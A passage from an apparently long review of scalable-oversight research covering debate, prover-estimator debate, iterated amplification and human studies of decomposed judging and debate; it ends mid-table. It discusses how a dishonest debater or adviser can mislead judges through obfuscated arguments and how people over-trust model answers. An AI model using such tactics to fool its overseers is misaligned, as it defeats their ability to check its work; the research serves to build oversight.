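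It is less certain how often people or AI systems can construct such arguments in ordinary language. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown this by experiment. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that people could get good at writing them with practice. She said that in mechanics she might sense that an argument took an oddly complicated route, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a normal argument looked like. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their paper on prover-estimator debate, treat the same experiments as a sign that debates may tend towards obfuscation in some settings, a stronger reading than Barnes's.

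### What a few checks can show

If the debaters can't point to the flaw, the judge can only check steps at random. If an argument has 100 steps, one of them wrong, and the judge has time to check ten, the judge has a 10% chance of finding the flaw. For a judge who started out thinking the argument was equally likely to be true or false, ten clean checks should lower the chance that it is false only from 50% to 47%.

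If a false argument has 20 wrong steps out of 100, checking ten steps will find at least one of them about 90% of the time. If all ten turn out to be correct, the chance that the argument is false falls to 9%. Ten checks work about as well on a million steps if a fifth of them are wrong. But if only one step in the million is wrong, the judge would have to check 900,000 to have a 90% chance of finding it.

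This is why Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to search it for a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws. They believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

They also put this in terms of complexity classes. The original results, PSPACE for plain debate and NEXP with cross-examination, assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have that, but they had hoped that an AI system's own compact way of understanding a problem would let it go straight to the flaw. If it can't, and the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, a judge can trust only answers to problems in the class MA. In MA, somebody writes out a complete proof of polynomial length, and a checker who may use random choices examines it. The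 whole argument therefore has to be short enough for the debaters to write down. Developers could then drop the debate, have each side write out its full argument, and let a model trained to imitate human judges read every step. The model could still check arguments much longer than a person could read, but the work would grow in proportion to their length.

Writing out every step doesn't help with knowledge that a model has learned from patterns in data, as the malware classifier did. For such knowledge, Barnes and Christiano turned to imitative generalisation, in which people judge a model's general rules. Barnes gave Filan the example of labelling photographs of dogs by breed. Developers search for a written guide that seems plausible in advance to people who know nothing about breeds, and that lets them correctly label photographs whose breeds are already known. A guide that identifies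 huskies by the snow in the picture might fit all of those photographs, but people would find it implausible. She said nobody had a practical version, because a guide to a hard subject would be too long for a person to read and very hard for a computer to search for.

### The same problem in iterated amplification

Plain amplification has no debater trying to win, but Barnes and Christiano think obfuscated arguments may limit it just as much. The person, or the model imitating the person, can split a question the model can answer into subquestions it can't.

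A model asked directly whether RSA-2048 is prime could run a quick test and answer no. But suppose a person divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and asks whether each range contains a factor. The model can only reply that each range probably contains none, which is true of at least 998 of them. The person combines these reasonable answers and concludes that the number is prime, and distillation then trains the model to give that answer. Asking how sure the model is about each range would help only if its stated confidence is accurate on questions that nobody can check.

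Both good and bad decompositions can produce a list of reasonable answers. A reply in the post's discussion points out that it may be impossible to tell a good decomposition from a bad one without unpacking all of it, which is the work amplification is meant to avoid.

### Making the prover show where the doubt is wrong

In the debates so far, an honest debater who can't locate the flaw loses. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol in June 2025 that lets this debater express doubt without locating anything. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026, a debate goes like this:

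1. Alice states whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol compares these with Bob's earlier probability for the whole claim, using random draws. If the two don't fit, Alice gains points for having named the right direction and loses points for the wrong one. Bob's score is always the exact opposite of hers.
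5. Alice chooses the subclaim to examine next, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. At the bottom, a person judges the claim directly, and Alice scores in the same way on the gap between Bob's probability and the person's answer.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims that a person could judge. One is false, and neither she nor her opponent, Bob, can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Because she doesn't know where the flaw is either, she gains nothing on average.

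The general proof shows that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a way of setting probabilities that she can't, on average, tell from the truth. But nobody can run the procedure that constructs Bob's strategy, because it uses the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds the strategy. The bound on Bob's computation also contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is about 134 million for nine subclaims, and each further subclaim multiplies it by eight. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that q stays small.

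### Why honest arguments have to be stable

A dishonest Bob can misuse his freedom to doubt. Suppose all ten of Alice's subclaims are true and her main claim needs every one of them. Bob gives the same 90% estimates as before and insists that the main claim is false. He is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only ten percentage points on each subclaim. If he can repeat this at each level, his error soon becomes too small for Alice to gain much from it.

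The protocol therefore rewards honest answers only if Alice can find a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if being off by at most ε on every subclaim leaves Bob off by at most ρ × ε on the claim they support. This ρ is the measure in Li and colleagues' protocol, and it is 10 for the argument with ten necessary parts.

The stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each level to make up for the shrinking error. Number the levels from d at the top down to 0 at the bottom, let the stake at level k be 1/ρᵏ, and let eₖ be Bob's error there. An honest Alice who always picks the subclaim on which Bob is most wrong can expect to gain at least

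eₖ/ρᵏ − eₖ₋₁/ρᵏ⁻¹

at each level above the bottom, and e₀ at the bottom, where a person supplies the answer. When these gains are added up, everything cancels except e_d/ρᵈ. Alice also receives a small opening reward for agreeing with Bob's first estimate, so her expected total is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ whatever Bob does. With ρ at 3 and d at 5, that is 1/729. If she lies on every question, her average can exceed zero only by an amount that Bob can make as small as he likes by computing more.

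Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob responds as well as he can, her best strategy is to answer almost all questions correctly. The proof assumes that, for nearly all questions, Alice can answer every subclaim in her own argument and the argument is stable. The result holds on average over many questions, so a single verdict can still be wrong. Developers could tell from Alice's average score whether training had worked.

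Without a stable argument, Alice still earns almost nothing by lying, but she may also earn nothing when she is honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. The main theorem in their first preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and joined as authors for the revision.

### Barnes's response

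In a reply below Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Barnes called the formal work a big accomplishment but said it shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions up. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading" and believed it would change. The July 2026 version keeps the title, though its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

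Irving replied that he agreed. He said that most later experiments on overseeing AI systems had been too weak to detect the problem, and that he wanted more debates with human participants and datasets designed to expose it.

Jacob Pfau, who is not an author of the protocol, pressed Barnes for her reasons. He suggested that the result should be news to most people who knew about obfuscated arguments, unless they had already realised that the problem was only about getting honest arguments accepted. Barnes said she had always seen it that way. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but she and Christiano had wanted a way to tell which arguments were honest. In her view, the new protocol doesn't solve their original examples.

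Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that their protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments when both are unstable. An honest physics argument with 30 claims, any of which could invalidate it if wrong, would still go unrewarded. But the protocol does prevent a false argument with the same structure from winning. This matters for the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, which relies on the protocol to rule out obfuscated arguments.

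Barnes saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because an honest debater can usually find a compact and stable argument. She allowed that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics and could have drawn more on independent lines of evidence. Second, a new protocol might detect when the debaters understand an argument well enough that they would know which branch held a flaw if there was one. Mathematicians understand the proof of a primality test this well, but when an argument divides a number's possible factors into ranges, nobody would know which range contained a factor.

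Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the result assumes two similar models with access to the same knowledge, and that a stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. Someone then has to judge whether the pieces are independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a person shown only three pieces can do that accurately.

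## Experiments in which people worked on parts of a problem

To test directly whether a person can judge one piece of a problem, researchers can show people that piece and hide or ration the rest. Ought began running such experiments in 2018, under the name factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the idea as solving hard problems by combining small contributions from people who don't know the big picture. In its thought experiment, the contributors are copies of one person, much as in HCH, but Ought had to use volunteers for real experiments.

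### Ten minutes on a stranger's program

From September to November 2018, Ought had programmers solve mathematical puzzles in relay. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both a mathematical idea and a working program. One puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player worked for ten minutes, using the problem statement, a shared document of notes and the code so far. Then a new player who had seen none of it took over. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes.

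Ought reported that 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 problems, about 47 hours of work in all. They solved four.

Some players spent their whole turn reading. One recalled opening a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a small job that could be understood on its own, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain involved 41 players and nearly seven hours of work, and it probably failed because of a bug in one line. The program had to remember which digits a number already contained, and that line recorded the first digit wrongly. To find the bug, a player had to understand both the problem and the code, which is hard to do in a ten-minute turn.

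These results provide little evidence about decomposition. Ought pointed out that some of the players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either. The average problem got seven turns, or 70 minutes, and many chains therefore stopped in less time than one person would have needed. Players also didn't have to split a problem into separate questions. They could all look at everything, and the only limit was the time they had to take it in.

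### Ninety seconds per question

Around the same time, Ought ran a stricter test with software called Mosaic, which arranges a question and its subquestions in a tree and shows each participant one of them at a time. Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that studies AI alignment) and similar organisations. Six of the sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Participants generally had 90 seconds per subquestion, except in the last session.

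A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few of the questions they tried. Ought was confident that the same people could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It hesitated to conclude more than that, except that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

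Ought changed its mind about the 90-second time limit because it made people frantic, which may have made the task harder than necessary. Limiting how much text each person could read and write (to 400 characters, for example) looked like a better way to keep the pieces small. Ought also added participants called oracles, who saw all the background and directly answered the subquestions that seemed least informative. Using oracles saves hours of work, but the experiment then tests only the subquestions that the other participants answer, and it relies on the experimenters to know which subquestions are easy.

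### One step of an argument about a film

Ought (2020) is the closest test so far of whether people can judge a leaf question without seeing the rest. It used reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, by writing subclaims and supporting each one with quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations against the claim.

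Each judge saw one step of this argument. Some saw a subclaim with about 200 characters of quotations for it and 200 against, taken from a review that could be 5,000 characters long. Others saw the main claim, its subclaims and quotations against the main claim, and had to assume that the subclaims were true. Judges gave the probability that the subclaim or main claim they were judging was true, and at least four people judged each step. The method accepted a main claim only if every step passed.

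For comparison, Ought also had people judge the same claims with either no evidence or quotations but no subclaims. It collected 2,722 judgments in total.

| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, judged one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

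These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the judgments, looking for ones that let few false claims through. People who saw only the claim and had to choose between true and false judged 20 of 51 claims correctly, no better than guessing, yet the chosen pass mark produced the 55% accuracy in the first row. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The 69% in the last row comes from a rule that in effect counted only the most doubtful judge of each step. When Ought used the median judge instead and required a probability of at least 75%, accuracy fell to 55%.

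Judges of the same step often disagreed widely. Bowkis and colleagues observe that current oversight methods assume a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, and that assumption failed here on short quotations from film reviews. Judges also tended to believe the claims they were shown, giving most steps an average probability above 50%, including steps whose claims the experts had written to be false. Averaging over more judges would reduce the effect of the disagreement but not this bias towards belief.

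At one intermediate pass mark, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but nothing in them connected the two. The reviewer was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could object only by quoting the review, and no quotation could directly show that the connection was missing.

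In another case the judges made a reasonable decision from the quotations they saw. The claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the clues were scattered through the review and nobody could fit them into a 200-character quotation. This is a failure of coverage, because no small set of quotations under that limit contained the answer.

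Twelve true claims failed at the same pass mark, six of them because the evidence was indirect. For example, a critic can make a film sound good by describing its scenes for a paragraph, without stating in any one sentence that it is good. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the twelve failures, so those eight are weak evidence of how well the judges did.

Ought listed other weaknesses. The people who chose the claims also built the arguments and knew the purpose of the experiment. The claims needed only small inferences from the text, and some judges saw more than one step of the same argument. Ought hoped that accuracy would rise with deeper arguments, and that judges who knew nothing about a subject could eventually check arguments by specialists in it. The experiment couldn't show that depth helps, because judges accepted only one more true claim and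 one fewer false claim when subclaims were added. This is the last experiment with people in Ought's list of its factored cognition work. The later entries, from September 2022, are a software library and a tutorial for building programs out of calls to language models.

### Summaries of summaries

In a much larger project at OpenAI, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). The books were mostly fiction and averaged more than 100,000 words. The researchers used a fixed rule to cut each book into passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary remained.

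Human labellers supplied the training signal at every level by writing summaries or choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text the model had summarised directly. A labeller at the top of the tree therefore compared a summary of the book with summaries of its parts, and didn't have to read the book. Having labellers read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per piece of training data.

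Two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and over 15% scored a 5, but the average was well below that of summaries written by people. Summaries of whole books also scored significantly lower than the separate tasks at any level of the tree. Wu and colleagues found this unsurprising, because errors from every level end up in the final summary.

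Some of the errors are impossible to detect from a single subtask. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The model, which had only that passage, reported a proposal of marriage, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. A labeller checking the summary against the passage would probably have approved it. Wu and colleagues also mention mysteries, where a detail may matter only because of something revealed much later, and resentment that builds through small incidents, each too minor to appear in its chapter's summary.

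So the project gives good evidence that composition can fail even when the separate tasks are easy for people. It gives less evidence about accuracy, because the scores rate the model's writing, and a poor score could come from either a weak model or labellers who had rewarded the wrong things. Even people who had read the whole book agreed on which of two model summaries was better only about 80% of the time, which limits how well anyone could have done.

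Human judgments from higher in the tree added little. Wu and colleagues trained one version of the model on only the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the summary that combined them. This version did about as well on whole books as versions trained on the full tree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers suspect that the higher tasks are hard to train on, partly because each new round of training changes the summaries that the next level receives.

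### Programs divided into functions

Decomposition helped people most in a study of program repair. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, recruited 30 programmers, 11 of them experts, to fix faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for contest problems. The work took 177 hours. On each of 30 test problems, a programmer received either the original program or a version that a model had divided into functions, each with a description of what it did. The model had learned to do this from records of earlier repairs and the programmers' comments on what had helped them.

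| | Fully repaired, original program | Fully repaired, divided program | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 56.7% | 90% | 2.4 times |
| Non-experts | 30% | 63.3% | 3.3 times |

With the divided programs, non-experts took 12 minutes instead of 40 to reach programs that passed 68% of the tests. They did about as well as experts who worked with the original programs. The instructions allowed people to stop after 30 minutes, though Wen and colleagues also report unassisted repairs that took more than an hour.

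Nearly all of the benefit came on hard problems, which Wen and colleagues define as those that took non-experts more than 40 minutes. Problems that took less than 25 minutes hardly benefited. The larger gain on harder problems is encouraging, but the programmers could see the problem and the whole program rather than isolated parts, and they learned from hidden tests whether a repair worked. The study shows that a good division makes a whole program easier to understand. Wen and colleagues left for later work the case that matters most for accuracy, programs with subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

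Smaller pieces were not always better. One comparison method turned every loop and condition into its own function. It produced the most functions and the simplest ones, but it did not help people much.

Programmers also couldn't tell in advance which division would help. Wen and colleagues showed them pairs of divided programs and asked which version would be easier to repair. The majority vote of three programmers per pair picked the version that had led to better repairs 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. GPT-4 was right 78.1% of the time after seeing a few examples from real repairs.

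This matters for iterated amplification, where a model learns to split questions by imitating people. If people judge splits no better than chance, the model will learn nothing useful about splitting. The finding is narrow, since it concerns ready-made divisions of a program that someone else has to debug, and people might be better at dividing their own questions. But it suggests that developers should measure which decompositions help people and not rely on opinions, even those of the people who will use them.

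### Newer studies

Few human studies of decomposed review have appeared since then. The two that come closest, both from 2026, used an AI model to split up the problem and do most of the answering.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, took 191 questions on which the model GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model split each question into nearly nine subtasks on average and answered them. It referred about a fifth of the subtasks, those on which its confidence was below 80%, to people recruited online who had no special expertise, and then combined all the answers. According to the paper's description of the method, these people saw the model's proposed answers, but according to its discussion of the results, they worked without them.

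Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, by 18 on very hard academic questions and by 10 on questions that required looking up facts. It fell by 41.7 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The samples were small, with about 30 questions for the long texts and 15 for GPQA. Human judgment also contributed little to the largest gain, because the model referred only 0.5% of the subtasks about long texts to people.

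Splitting made no difference on three sets of questions about deception. In some of these, the task was to decide whether an AI system in a conversation was pursuing a hidden aim. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation by subject matter, producing subtasks about gardening advice, for example, but none about whether the system was behaving suspiciously. People could have answered every subtask perfectly without addressing the original question. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to take the purpose of the evaluation into account when it splits a task.

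*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, from October 2026, describes a later version of the method with that change. A Gemini model had to explain how each subtask was relevant to the overall aim. It filled in the answers it was confident about, and raters could edit those, answer the rest and review the final response. The study covered 3,957 questions and 416 raters, who worked with or without assistance. For each question, it used the most common answer of three raters.

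With subtasks, the raters' accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. It rose by 11.5 points on questions that Gemini got right by itself, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on those Gemini got wrong. The raters became more accurate mainly by agreeing with the model more often. On one set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, leaving people little to do except approve them. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

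The raters were in a position much like that of the person in later rounds of iterated amplification, who is supposed to improve on what one copy of the model would say alone. In this experiment, people who had the model's answers to subtasks caught fewer of its mistakes than people who didn't.

In other recent studies, people could see the whole task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. Participants missed small errors with large effects when they read a long list of the agent's steps with summaries in between. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success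 at finding defects varied a lot.

Ought's judges also had trouble noticing what was missing. People who can see the whole problem have this trouble too, so hiding the rest of the problem can't be the only cause. If an experiment tests people only on parts, researchers may blame decomposition for mistakes those people would have made anyway. A fair test would have similar people judge both the parts and the whole.

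### What small experiments can prove

None of these studies raised the difficulty of the problems step by step while measuring how accurately people judged the subtasks. Ought varied the size of the arguments but kept the claims the same. Wen and colleagues compared easy problems with hard ones, but they measured finished repairs rather than judgments of subtasks. Wu and colleagues had scores for each level of the tree, but the levels differ in how far they are from the book's text, not in how hard the book is. The experiments therefore don't show whether people stay accurate on leaf questions as problems get harder.

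People also disagree about whether experiments of this size could settle the matter. In an online discussion of Ought's work, one participant asked whether iterated amplification might succeed even if nobody could get people with limited time to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. A more optimistic participant agreed that it might. He didn't expect a small group to solve the exercise without extra tools, and he didn't think Ought had either, since Ought had long planned to reuse stored answers and let software do some of the splitting.

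His main reason was that a group of ten people is far smaller than the tree of people iterated amplification is supposed to approximate, which might contain 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰. If each person consults two others, the tree needs only 99 levels below the top, and training would take 99 rounds if distillation were perfect. Even something close to brute force might work at that size, and results from ten people are little evidence about what would happen there. He thought Ought had picked tasks where success would support a case for safety, and had not been looking for tasks where failure would refute the idea.

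This is a good defence of the relay and Mosaic experiments, where people mostly ran out of time. If splitting a question makes it take ten times as long to answer, a model that has learned to answer the subquestions removes most of the extra time. It's a weaker defence of the results on film reviews. Those judges had only a few hundred characters to read, and they still failed to notice when evidence was missing and leaned towards believing false claims. A model trained to imitate them would make the same mistakes, and running 10³⁰ copies of it would not correct them. Ought proposed making each step simpler, which would need larger trees, and letting the opposing expert explain an objection in words, but it had tried neither.

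The defence also makes the idea hard to test. If small-scale failures don't count against it, the evidence has to come from successes. People have succeeded mostly on tasks where someone could check the answer anyway, because labellers could read the whole novel or hidden tests could be run on the program. Those successes don't show that people could judge a research plan part by part when no expert can assess the whole.

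A more informative experiment could test single steps without building a large tree. Researchers could take steps from proofs in the first, fifth and tenth chapters of a mathematics textbook, add an error to half of them, and ask people who hadn't read the book to check them, with the same time and amount of context for each step. If accuracy fell in the later chapters, the leaf questions would be getting harder along with the problems, and adding more people or more levels wouldn't by itself make up for that.

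## Experiments in which people judged debates

Since 2022, most experiments with human judges have tested a simple form of debate. Two debaters argue about a whole question, and a person reads the exchange and picks an answer. The debates are short and, unlike the 2019 and 2020 physics debates, have no rules that narrow them to a single disputed step.

### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

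Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, to give the debaters more information than the judge. The debaters read the text, and the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported the first results in two papers from 2022. They tried one-turn debates and then two-turn debates, and found that neither helped people answer hard questions. Carro and colleagues classify these as short debates without full access to the information.

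Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let the judge decide when to end a debate. Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges, 12 of them students on New York University's debating team. Each question concerned a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters and had two possible answers. In each round a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew they came from the story. The judge could ask questions, and after every round gave a probability for each answer.

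Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates. They were right in 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single adviser argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time and the judge could ask questions. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would turn up by chance about 4% of the time. The data are consistent with a true advantage for debate of anywhere from zero to 21 percentage points. The comparison also wasn't fully controlled, because the consultancies started four months after the debates and the group of debaters changed during the study.

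Still, 84% accuracy is high for people who saw on average 3.5% of the story. Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect method would have reached about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct.

The judges were worse at setting their confidence than at picking the right answer. A judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge assigned to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so judges in consultancies would have scored better by ignoring the adviser and saying 50%. They were right three times in four, but a judge who is 95% sure of the wrong answer scores about −4.3, and such mistakes were common enough to outweigh the gains from correct answers. When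 judges in debates were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time.

Michael and colleagues read all the debates that ended in a wrong verdict (24, judging by their percentages). In 11, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. In nine, the judge overlooked a clear argument. In eight, the judge stopped after one round or right after changing their mind, so the debaters had no chance to reply. Some debates had more than one of these faults. A rule requiring one more round would deal with the early stops. Consultancy mostly failed because the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, which happened in 13 of its 25 wrong verdicts. Questioning the adviser for longer wouldn't guarantee that the judge would get it.

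"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" concludes that debate should improve as debaters become more skilled, while consultancy should get worse. It bases this on a comparison between students and GPT-4, which was a weaker debater. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between students and 78% after GPT-4 debates. After consultancies, they were right 74% of the time with students and 80% with GPT-4. Neither difference is statistically reliable on its own, and GPT-4 differed from the students in more than skill. It was such a poor liar that judges of its consultancies did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

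Akbir Khan and colleagues looked for the same trend in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Language models debated questions over three rounds about texts hidden from the judges. Human judges became more accurate as the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this line of work, treats such a trend as evidence that overseers could still judge well if the stronger AI system were optimised further.

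### Why a hidden text may flatter debate

The judges in these experiments lack only information, and could answer the question themselves if they read the story. But a person overseeing a more capable AI system may have all the documents and still not follow the reasoning, and quoting the documents will not solve that problem.

The quotations give debate a second advantage. When a debater quotes the line in which a character boards the ship, the judge knows that the line exists and can usually understand it, so an honest debater with a good quotation has something close to proof. Neither side can offer comparable evidence in a dispute about whether an experiment is relevant to the next AI system. Persuasive debaters may have helped Khan's judges partly because the best way to persuade someone in these debates is to find the right passage.

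The honest debater's job is also easy. Both debaters have read the whole story, so the honest one can nearly always find the error in the other's account. Obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither side can locate, are unlikely to arise when the text takes half an hour to read.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment covers only a limited kind of expertise gap, and that larger gaps in knowledge or reasoning could give different results. They say their dishonest debaters may have missed the best strategies for lying. Their judges also started without opinions, and in 91% of debates they gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% before hearing any argument. But the experiment was harder than real oversight in one respect, because judges couldn't look anything up or ask anyone else.

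### Checking a model that is usually right

In practice, overseers will often know what the AI system has answered and that its answers are usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people in that position. They began by re-examining a well-known success from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model did alone. Bowman's team credited strategies such as cross-examining the model.

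There may be a less encouraging explanation for the results on one of the two sets of questions, a test of factual knowledge called MMLU. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. In the transcripts, participants who ended up right had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who ended up wrong (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and those who sent none did best.

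That strategy can score higher than either partner alone, even if nobody checks anything. Suppose each question has two options, a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest, and a model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. The person alone scores 70%. Together they score 85%, because the person answers the 40% they know and the model is right on three-quarters of the rest. If the model improves to 95%, the team scores 97%, and the person adds only two points. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the person adds nothing. The team is never more accurate than the model on the questions the person can't answer, which are the ones for which people need an oversight method.

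The same pattern did not appear in Bowman's other set of questions, from QuALITY. For these, participants had five minutes with a long story, so they rarely knew an answer themselves.

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. People who also read a one-turn debate, with the model's arguments for each answer, were right 73% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from the model alone.

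People had much more time in the second experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". For each answer, half of the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check it.

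The group with the extra guidance got 73% right and the other group got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After about 16 hours of research each, people did no better than they would have by copying GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time.

Participants also grew more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would, on average, have lost confidence in the wrong answers. Participants' confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But many treated a failure to find anything against the answer as support for it. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Failing to find a mistake is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one, and here it often wouldn't have. Experts who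 reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its research questions would steer a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. They tested only simple methods, and say that little can be learned about full debates from their results. They propose a harder comparison for future work, open consultancy, in which the adviser gives the answer it thinks is right. They know of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with this kind of advice from an up-to-date model.

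This comparison shows how much better debate looks when it is compared with the usual consultancy. There, the adviser is wrong half the time by design, so a judge who always believes the adviser is right 50% of the time. If the adviser in Michael's experiment had been honest and right 90% of the time, a judge who always believed the adviser would have been more accurate than the judges of the debates. But that judge would have had no protection if the adviser had started to lie, so comparing a method with open consultancy is a fair way to test whether it adds accuracy today, but not whether it would catch deception.

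### Debates about facts on which people have a view

Salman Rahman and colleagues studied the role of judges' prior opinions in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They used factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people have firm views, and compared judges who began with mainstream beliefs to judges who began as sceptics. They found that debate helped judges assess the claims.

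Carro and colleagues adapted this design for subjects people know less about. They chose ten scientific and technical developments, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. Each of the 507 participants judged a single debate or consultancy. Participants first said whether they thought the development had happened. The experimenters kept the numbers of right and wrong starting beliefs roughly equal so they could see how often a debate corrected people and how often it misled them.

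One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned the flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for research and concluded that such aircraft weren't viable. Two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides for three rounds of up to 100 words each. One pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. The other replied that supersonic aircraft couldn't have been banned because no reliable ones existed.

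A judge who had heard of Concorde could decide this easily. Other judges had only the debaters' conflicting assertions, because there were no certified quotations and the instructions forbade looking anything up. This makes the experiment a stricter test than the story debates.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages allow the underlying counts to be worked out, including those for two further groups, who read a debate and answered again before they discussed it with others:

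| What the judges read | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong judges who changed to the right answer | Right judges who changed to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
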